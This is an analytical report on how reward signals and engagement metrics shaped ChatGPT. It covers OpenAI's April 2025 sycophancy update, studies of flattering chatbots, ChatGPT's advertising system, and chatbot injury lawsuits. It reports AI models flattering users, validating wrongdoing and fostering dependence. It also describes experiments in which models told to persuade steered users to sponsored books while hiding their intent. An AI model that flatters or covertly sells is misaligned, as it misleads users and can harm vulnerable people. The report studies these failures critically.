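The rating combines several reward signals. Among the things OpenAI considers are whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The company says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. It has not published a formula, but the simplest version would be:

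reward = Σ (weight of signal × the answer's score on that signal)

A user's thumbs-up applies to an answer the model has already given, but training requires ratings for new answers. Developers usually train a separate model on past ratings to predict how people would rate the new answers. OpenAI did not say whether it handled the thumbs data this way.

This reward has the same form as the ranking score, a weighted sum of predictions about the viewer. The table compares the two.

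| | Ranking score | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the software scores | Posts that other people wrote | Answers that the model wrote |
| Typical inputs | Predicted likes, replies and reports | Correctness, safety and users' approval |
| Who sets the weights | The platform | The developer |
| When the software uses it | Each time someone opens the feed | During training, before release |
| Effect of a high score | The post moves up for one viewer | Similar answers become more likely for all users |

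The last two rows show why a bad weight is harder to correct in training. A platform can change a ranking weight and see the effect in the next feed. A developer that changes a reward weight must train the model again or go back to an older one, because the model's parameters already reflect the old weight. Training also changes what the model writes, so after many rounds it may produce flattery that no earlier version would have written.

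### A flattering answer and an accurate one

After the April update, a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Suppose the model writes two answers to that question during training. The primary signal, which always has a weight of 1, covers accuracy and helpfulness. The second is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. All the numbers are invented.

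| Answer | Primary signal | Chance of a thumbs-up | Reward without thumbs signal | Thumbs weight of 0.3 | Thumbs weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Few people would pay for this" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| "This has potential" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

Once the thumbs weight passes 0.5, training pushes the model toward the flattering answer instead of the accurate one. At a weight of 0.6, the primary signal still favors accuracy by 0.20, but the thumbs signal favors flattery by 0.24. A developer could therefore keep its rule against flattery and keep rewarding compliance with it, yet still train a model that flatters.

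OpenAI's explanation of the real case is similar. It believes the changes in the update together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It still considers thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was useful or only pleasant to read. Facebook's angry face was similarly ambiguous.

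### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic. Its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, linked to the Model Spec's "avoid_sycophancy" section. The link, preserved in a copy on Longterm Wiki, leads to the version dated April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update.

Besides the thumbs signal, the update included changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

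Before the release, OpenAI checked the model in several ways:

- Offline evaluations, which involve no real users, generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, the users who tried it seemed to like it.
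- Some expert testers, who chat with a model to judge its behavior, said it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

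OpenAI published its first account that week and the longer one on May 2. In the first, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback but did not mention a new reward signal. The programmer Willison (2025) had called that account "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

In the second account, OpenAI also committed to treating problems such as unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to expert testers, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. These changes all leave the decision with OpenAI and give users and outside reviewers no say in what the company rewards.

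#### What employees added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. Their article differs from the company's account in two important ways.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss how the new version validated users excessively. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed the problem without formally reporting it as sycophancy. Even so, some staff understood the problem more precisely than "slightly off" suggests.

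The remedy also differed. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, though OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced". Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI restored the March version anyway because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. The most extreme flattery ended within days, but a milder form lasted for months, until GPT-5, a less validating default model, arrived in August.

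### Return visits as a measure of success

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial among colleagues who cared more about research. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

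That measure influenced the April release. OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred the version OpenAI eventually chose and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI said that its A/B tests track usage patterns as well as ratings, but it did not report this result.

User reactions therefore shaped the update twice, first as a training reward and then as a reason to choose one version over others. Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training would end only the first influence. A company that builds 20 versions and releases the one people return to most is still optimizing for return visits, even if it doesn't reward them in training.

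In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. But it also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

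Return visits are a better measure than time spent, because they don't penalize a quick, complete answer. But someone who returns for praise counts the same as someone who returns for useful answers. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who are already lonely may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that it harmed them, but the result is a reason not to treat frequent use as evidence of benefit.

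Averages can also hide rare harms. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If all seven got worse while everyone else became slightly happier, the average would still improve.

Some users disliked GPT-5 and called it colder. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. His message declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their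 goals", and repeated that return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

OpenAI was not yet showing ads in ChatGPT at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman delayed the company's advertising plans in a "code red" memo around the start of December to concentrate on improving the product. But a subscription business also needs people to come back, so OpenAI already had a commercial reason to pursue return visits.

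### Do people prefer sycophantic models?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. When users asked for general advice, the models did so about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

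*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight rounds of conversation. The chatbot had two versions, both using GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

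| Outcome in the live-chat experiment | Sycophantic version compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The study's design limits what we can conclude from the last two rows. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of the user, so participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often read neutral answers as mild approval. They also asked participants whether they would return, but did not observe whether they did.

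Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side and a challenging one that offered counterarguments. In one study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three, unlabeled and in random order, and chose which they would most like to continue. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

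This is better evidence that people like validation for its own sake, though 45.4% preferred something else. A developer that has to choose one default and picks the most popular version will give everyone the sycophantic one.

The preference seems to last beyond a first conversation. In a separate three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 participants to one of the three chatbots or to none, and asked those with a chatbot to discuss a personal topic with it every other day. People with the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt more understood than those with the neutral version. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time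 with other people. These effects are small, but the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, unlike many commercial assistants.

None of these experiments measured whether people come back to a sycophantic model on their own. Participants stated whether they intended to return, chose a favorite or followed a schedule. The best behavioral evidence is OpenAI's A/B test, and the public knows its result only through employees.

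Some users notice sycophancy and dislike it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants gave chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic much higher sycophancy ratings than less sycophantic ones, which suggests that people can recognize the behavior when asked about it. Users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) expressed distrust and frustration at constant praise, and some suspected that closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." were meant to increase engagement. People who write such comments are probably more alert to the problem than most. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

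### Sycophancy before and after the update

The thumbs signal cannot explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update. Their first experiments used scenarios in which that version had sided with people the Reddit community thought were wrong. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also endorsed users' actions more than people did. Earlier training on human preferences is a plausible cause, but the study did not test causes.

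*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), based on an experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy in models over time. It used a language model to rate chatbots' answers for flattery and agreement on scales from 1 to 9. The finding is some evidence against the idea that competition for users makes each model more flattering than the last. It also gives little sign that OpenAI has solved the problem, and the company was still reducing flattery in GPT-6 in October 2026.

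It is hard to be more precise because results depend heavily on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models dropped their first answer in favor of the user's 58.2% of the time, and that some models matched their answers to users' views in more than 90% of cases. These rates measure different behaviors, and they vary with the language, the topic and whether a claim begins "I believe" or "They believe". As the paper's title indicates, they also differ by how people access a model, so a test through a developer's programming interface may not reflect what app users see.

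### The drift prediction

The April episode closely fits the drift prediction that behavior will follow the metric until outsiders notice. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, added a reward that sometimes favored it, and released a model that broke the rule because users in a test liked the model. The prediction needs one correction, though, because some of OpenAI's own staff noticed the problem before the release. They could not stop the release, and it took public complaints to get the problem addressed.

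OpenAI reacted much faster than Facebook, which did not cut the weight of the angry reaction until two years after its 2018 ranking change. This is probably partly because anyone could see the flattery in a single answer and post it online, whereas no Facebook user could see the effect of a ranking weight. The milder sycophancy of the March version was harder to ridicule, and it stayed in the default model for months. This suggests that the speed of the correction depended on how obvious the fault was, so drift too slight to notice in one answer could last much longer.

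But the case shows only that a metric can override a written rule, not how often this happens. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and this one is well documented because it failed visibly. The public would probably never hear about a conflict between a reward and the Model Spec if staff fixed it during testing or if nobody noticed it. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI to explain the cause, because they cannot retrain the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappears. OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

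### The disclosure prediction

The record is mixed on whether the public will learn about optimization mainly from leaks, courts and statutes.

| Fact | How the public learned it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs ratings | OpenAI, within about a week of the release |
| Expert testers had doubts before the release | OpenAI, in the same account |
| OpenAI pays attention to return visits | OpenAI, in August 2025 |
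| Test users came back more often to the version it released | Employees, in November 2025 |
| OpenAI set a goal of 5% more daily users | Employees, in November 2025 |
| The weight of the thumbs signal | Not public |

OpenAI published the first three facts although no law required it to, so a strict version of the disclosure prediction is wrong. Facebook never volunteered anything comparable about its 2018 ranking change. But the facts that link the model's behavior to the growth of the business came from employees, and the platforms were also most secretive about that link.

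OpenAI also published its account after the flattery had become a public embarrassment and it had withdrawn the model, so it had little to lose by explaining the cause. It said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but outsiders do not know how it measures that satisfaction or how much weight it now has. One candid account of a failure is weak evidence that a developer will disclose a reward that is good for business. A developer would give stronger evidence by announcing such a reward before anyone complained, or by regularly reporting how often it had blocked a release because of its sycophancy tests.

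## Advertising in AI assistants

OpenAI published its advertising principles in January 2026, a few weeks before it showed the first ads in ChatGPT. Its conduct since then is the best available test of the revenue prediction. According to that prediction, when no published rule covers a decision, a company that relies on advertising will favor holding users' attention and serving advertisers.

### How an ad reaches a ChatGPT user

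Logged-in adults may see ads in ChatGPT if they use the Free plan or the Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI shows no ads on its Plus, Pro or Business plans, or to users it believes are under 18.

ChatGPT selects ads based on the topic of the user's conversation, their past chats and their past interactions with ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can turn off the use of past chats in their settings. Advertisers write "context hints" that describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. The software uses these hints as guidance, and advertisers cannot reserve an exact phrase. A custom language model interprets what the user wants across several messages and runs an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

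In February, OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. Its current help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", so money now counts too. The page gives no formula, but an auction of this kind usually works as follows:

score = bid × relevance

price the winner pays = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

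Suppose a meal-kit company bids $4 per click for an ad with a relevance of 0.9, and a cookware shop bids $5 for an ad with a relevance of 0.6. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the meal-kit company 3.6 and the cookware shop 3.0, so the meal-kit company wins despite its lower bid, as can also happen in Meta's auction. If the woman clicks, the company pays $3.33 (3.0 ÷ 0.9). The cookware shop would have to bid more than $6 to win.

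The ad appears below the answer with a "sponsored" label. The woman can dismiss it, ask why she is seeing it, delete her ad data or turn off personalization. She can also opt out of ads if she accepts fewer free messages a day. Go subscribers have to upgrade to a more expensive plan to avoid ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*.

### From a US test to 83 countries

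In 2024 Altman called ads "a last resort" and said combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling", according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that by November 2025 he was no longer "totally against" ads, though he said letting companies pay for a better ranking would be "catastrophic".

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on February 9, 2026. Early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, and media buyers said OpenAI quoted them about $60 per 1,000 views. In May the company opened a self-service tool to smaller businesses and let advertisers pay per click, as it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). By August, advertisers could ask OpenAI to find people likely to buy, and could target by location or with "custom audiences", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*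 (2026). That month ads reached the United Kingdom, Brazil, Japan and much of the EU. By October ads were available in 83 countries and OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

In September OpenAI began testing a new ad format, Sponsored Agents, which lets a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it introduced a larger visual format, which can appear while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)).

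At the end of August, OpenAI's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is $250 million a quarter, about 2.5% of the $10 billion in total revenue that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports for the third quarter. OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion.

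OpenAI has much larger goals of $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If ad sales were never above the August rate earlier in the year, they brought in at most about $550 million in the first 200 days. OpenAI would then need almost $2 billion in the last four months of 2026, about six times the August pace.

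OpenAI could try to get there by showing more ads or by making each one more effective. Only 43.4% of eligible US users were seeing ads, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). Digiday also cites a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who found that each visit from a ChatGPT ad earned US online shops $0.89, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a paid Google search result. Advertisers who notice that difference will want OpenAI to close it.

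### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI set out five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Two concern its mission and users' control over their data, and the other three contain the commitments most relevant here.

| Commitment | Where OpenAI makes it | Could outsiders detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | Ad principles, with related rules in the Model Spec | A large bias, but probably not a small one |
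| Conversations stay private from advertisers | Ad principles | Only if an advertiser or employee revealed it |
| No optimization for time spent | January version of the ad principles, with a narrower commitment in OpenAI's explanation of the Model Spec | No, because the evidence is internal |

OpenAI's advertising principles name no auditor and set no penalty for breaking them. If OpenAI broke them, it could lose users. It could also face a case for deceiving consumers, either from the US Federal Trade Commission or under state laws like the one New Mexico used against Meta, though a regulator would first need evidence.

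#### Answer independence

An advertiser could test this commitment by switching its campaign on and off at random and asking ChatGPT the same questions each time. Suppose ChatGPT normally recommends a particular meal kit in 20% of relevant answers. If advertising raised that to 40%, the advertiser would need about 80 answers with the campaign on and 80 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If advertising raised it only to 22%, the advertiser would need about 6,500 answers of each kind. Checking even one brand for a two-point bias would therefore take a lot of work, and OpenAI could profit from a bias of that size across thousands of brands.

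This test would also miss a model that tended to steer people toward things they could buy. Because ads depend on the topic of the conversation, such a model would create more chances to sell ads without favoring any advertiser. OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for what is "most helpful to you" should rule this out, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an extra suggestion about cookware was meant to help the user or to create an opening for an ad.

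#### Privacy from advertisers

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not the conversations themselves. Advertisers can still infer something about the people who click. For example, a travel company could run one group of ads with context hints about honeymoons and another with hints about retirement trips, and put a different tracking tag in each group's links. Someone who arrives through a honeymoon link has probably been discussing a wedding. The inference would sometimes be wrong, because hints do not guarantee where an ad appears. Even when it is right, OpenAI would have kept its promise not to share conversations.

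OpenAI also receives information from advertisers, whose websites can use its measurement tools to report a purchase or sign-up that follows a click. OpenAI says these reports help it show more relevant ads. The commitment to limit what advertisers learn about ChatGPT's users does not restrict what OpenAI learns about those users' shopping.

#### Time spent

In January, OpenAI wrote under the heading "Long-term value", "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Its February post repeats the heading but not that sentence. The post ends with a list of what "will always remain true", which covers independent answers, private conversations and user control. OpenAI has not withdrawn the earlier commitment.

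Even if OpenAI keeps this promise, it could show more ads by increasing the number of answers people receive, because ads appear below answers. Ten short exchanges in five minutes give it more places for ads than one long answer that takes ten minutes to read. A company could therefore increase the number of messages or daily visits and still truthfully say that it does not optimize for time spent. OpenAI has said it wants to increase daily visits.

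### Rules on which ads may run, and where

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) are more detailed than its principles. They prohibit scams and ads for gambling, alcohol and politics, among other things. They also bar ads from conversations that would embarrass a brand, such as those about weapons, and from conversations in which the user seems vulnerable. Examples of vulnerability include grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship and unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

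Software reviews ads before they run, and staff review some of the harder cases. Users can also report ads. The policies do not specify how certain OpenAI must be that an advertiser is committing fraud before it bans them. Meta also left its threshold out of its public rules, and that threshold turned out to matter a great deal.

OpenAI prohibits ads for individual jobs and homes, which excludes some of the kinds of ads that led to discrimination cases against Meta. But approved US advertisers may promote credit cards, personal loans and mortgages, and OpenAI has published no rule on how evenly these ads must reach different groups of people. OpenAI's standard reports to advertisers list views, clicks, spending and conversions, but not the gender and location data that Ali and colleagues used to study delivery on Facebook.

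When the test began, OpenAI said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, in the most important revision so far, it stopped blocking ads by default from conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice, but kept the exclusions for vulnerable users. Its software therefore has to distinguish a man comparing savings accounts, who may now see an ad for a bank, from one who says he can't pay his rent, who should not.

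OpenAI had said the original limit applied during its test, so changing it did not break a promise, and the company recorded the change in a public changelog. However, the change suits advertisers. Financial companies' share of US ad spending on ChatGPT rose from 2% in April to 13% in September, according to Sensor Tower figures published by Digiday. Some of that growth may have come from later changes to which financial ads OpenAI accepts, or from more banks trying a new service.

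### How other companies pay for their assistants

In May 2025, Google began showing ads on desktop computers in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, and by December it had extended the ads to eleven more countries, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Google already sold ads beside search results, so it was protecting an existing business, while OpenAI was adding a new one.

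Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who talks to the assistant about hiking may later see an ad for boots in their feed. Even when the assistant's answers contain no ads, the conversations can be commercially useful to Meta because they reveal what people might buy. A promise like OpenAI's answer independence would not address this use of conversations.

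In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and unrequested product placements, and said it would explain its reasons if it reconsidered. It also ran Super Bowl commercials ridiculing OpenAI's decision to show ads, SiliconANGLE reports. The AI search company Perplexity has dropped ads entirely, according to the guide *LLM Ads Explained* (2026).

Anthropic can afford its promise not to show ads more easily than OpenAI could. It had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, and much of its growth came from its coding tool. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, so OpenAI needs another way to cover the cost of serving the rest. Because the two companies differ in both finances and customers, comparing them is a weaker test of advertising.

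### What happens when the model does the selling

OpenAI keeps ads out of the answer itself. Experiments in which the model promotes products help show how much depends on that separation.

In the most realistic study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to choose a book from a real catalog. Participants could keep the book or exchange it for $1. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

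| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

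Detection accuracy is the share of sponsored books among those a participant identified as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

Listing sponsored books first in a chat did not work significantly better than ranking them higher on a search page. The large effect came from the model's own words, and labels did not significantly reduce it. This suggests that ChatGPT's "sponsored" label protects users much less than OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of the answer.

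Participants did not seem to regret being persuaded. They kept their book at about the same rate in every condition, and when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. A book is a small purchase, though, and people might react differently to a loan. The researchers also told the models to persuade, so the results show what a company could do but not whether any company does it.

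Models tend to comply with such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier study of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator nudged them toward it. The new paper repeated the test on twelve models with similar results, then tested ways for users to protect themselves. The most effective was adding a short request to the question, which reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two from OpenAI. The paper's title suggests asking for a table, which many people might do anyway. Others would need a reason to be suspicious, and in the book experiment fewer than one in four people noticed a bias when the chatbot was persuading them without labels.

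*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 participants, also found that people struggled to detect ads in a chatbot's answers. Once they learned about the ads, they considered them manipulative. Adding ads lowered the model's performance on some benchmarks by only about 2%, so ordinary quality tests might not reveal the ads either.

### Will the commitments last?

Critics expect the need for revenue to weaken the commitments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in January 2026 that advertisers would want more than a labeled box, because ChatGPT's appeal lies in personalized conversation. It also argued that users cannot check whether OpenAI has adjusted answers to favor a product. It wants regulators to ban paid influence over answers, require independent audits, and require companies to separate the staff who optimize ads from those who align the model.

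Sponsored Agents partly support the first of these arguments. Eight months after its announcement, OpenAI was testing ads that users can chat with. A user still has to click on an ad to start the chat, so this is not advertising inside an ordinary answer. The principle of answer independence covers "the answers ChatGPT gives you", but a business's sponsored agent can presumably promote that business. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise while paid persuasion became a larger part of the product. In the book experiment, labels did little to weaken this kind of persuasion.

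OpenAI says it values trust more than extra ad revenue. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, points to a button that lets users ask ChatGPT for its opinion of an ad. She expects this to "reinforce neutrality", though some advertisers dislike it, according to MediaPost's *Simo*. She also says ads pay for a better product for people who would otherwise get a weaker one. Some research supports the idea that users accept this trade. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users preferred a version supported by ads, while subscribers preferred to keep paying.

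The argument about trust is convincing at OpenAI's present size. The company's roughly 100 million paying customers would bring in $9.6 billion a year if each paid the US price of Go. If biased answers doubled ad revenue from $1 billion to $2 billion, but about one in ten of those customers left in protest, OpenAI would lose the whole gain. But if ad revenue reached OpenAI's goal of $100 billion, a bias that raised it by only 10% would bring in $10 billion, more than all of those subscriptions. Subscription revenue will probably grow too, but unless it keeps pace with ad revenue, the financial case for protecting trust will weaken.

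The argument also assumes that users would notice a loss of independence. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. This is some evidence that people tolerate clearly separated ads, but it would be poor evidence that answers were unbiased. In the book experiment, participants who used the chatbots rated their experience more highly than those who used the search page, even when the chatbots were steering them.

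### The revenue prediction so far

OpenAI has kept the commitments that outsiders can observe. It labels ads, places them below answers and offers plans without them, and there is no public evidence that an advertiser has influenced an answer. It has also given up some revenue, for instance by excluding individual job and housing ads and by letting free users opt out.

OpenAI has mostly made changes that advertisers would want where its principles allowed them. It began to consider bids as well as relevance, and relaxed the limits on where ads can appear. In February it promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and by August it offered custom audiences, though these may have limits that keep the promise. It has also not ruled out putting ads on more of its paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. These changes fit the prediction, but any new advertising business would also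 make them as it grew, and none of this shows that OpenAI has made the model itself worse for users.

There is even less evidence for the part of the prediction about holding attention. OpenAI was already trying to increase daily use before it sold ads, so advertising cannot be the original cause. Ads also make up only about 2.5% of its revenue, so the company does not yet rely on them.

A better test will be possible if advertising grows to a quarter or more of OpenAI's revenue. Researchers could then ask the same model the same questions on plans with and without ads, and compare how often the answers mention products or invite another message. A difference that grew with ad revenue would support the prediction. Even without a difference, OpenAI might have trained every version of the model in a way that helped ads, so researchers would also need to compare ChatGPT with assistants that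 have no ads.

The most direct evidence would be in OpenAI's internal records. When OpenAI tests a new model, it presumably learns whether people who use the model see and click on more ads. The prediction would be right if OpenAI released a model because it earned more, even though users liked it less, and wrong if OpenAI repeatedly gave up ad revenue to release better models. European auditors and regulators may be able to ask for such records from 2027. In the United States, they would probably become public only through a lawsuit or a leak.

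## Where the comparison between platforms and AI developers fails

The five predictions assume that an AI developer is in much the same position as a social-media company. Their positions differ in at least six ways, and each difference affects some predictions more than others.

### Who is responsible for a bad answer

A specification governs the company's own product rather than its users, so it makes the company responsible for conduct that content rules would attribute to someone else. When a ChatGPT answer breaks the Model Spec, for example, the user has usually done nothing wrong.

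In US law, Section 230 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. This protection suits a feed of users' posts better than a chatbot, because the model generates the chatbot's answers, as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains. A developer could argue that the answers derive from other people's writing in the training data, but that is hard to sustain when the model writes new text in response to a prompt. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers chatbots, and it has not been central to the individual injury suits against AI companies so far.

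Another legal commentary, Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, distinguishes hosting content from generating it. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook even when its algorithms suggested Hamas content to users, because Facebook had not created it. That protection may not cover a company whose AI writes or transforms what users see.

This difference between platforms and developers may be shrinking, because platforms are losing some of their protection. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from lawsuits. Mike Masnick criticizes the ruling in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, arguing that the law's main benefit was to end weak cases at the earliest stage.

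#### The Character.AI case

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected a request to dismiss Garcia's claims on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it.

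The defendants also argued that the app was a service, which would have put it outside product liability law. Conway rejected this too. According to Moody's, she reasoned that the claims arose from features such as the lack of age checks, not from the ideas the chatbot expressed.

The ruling is a weak precedent. The free speech group FIRE, in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the First Amendment analysis cursory. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. A higher court is unlikely to review the ruling, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The settlement also ruled out a trial that might have made internal records public.

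#### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for defective design, inadequate warnings, negligence and deceptive business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in Raine's conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death and says it has since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress (CBS News, *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*).

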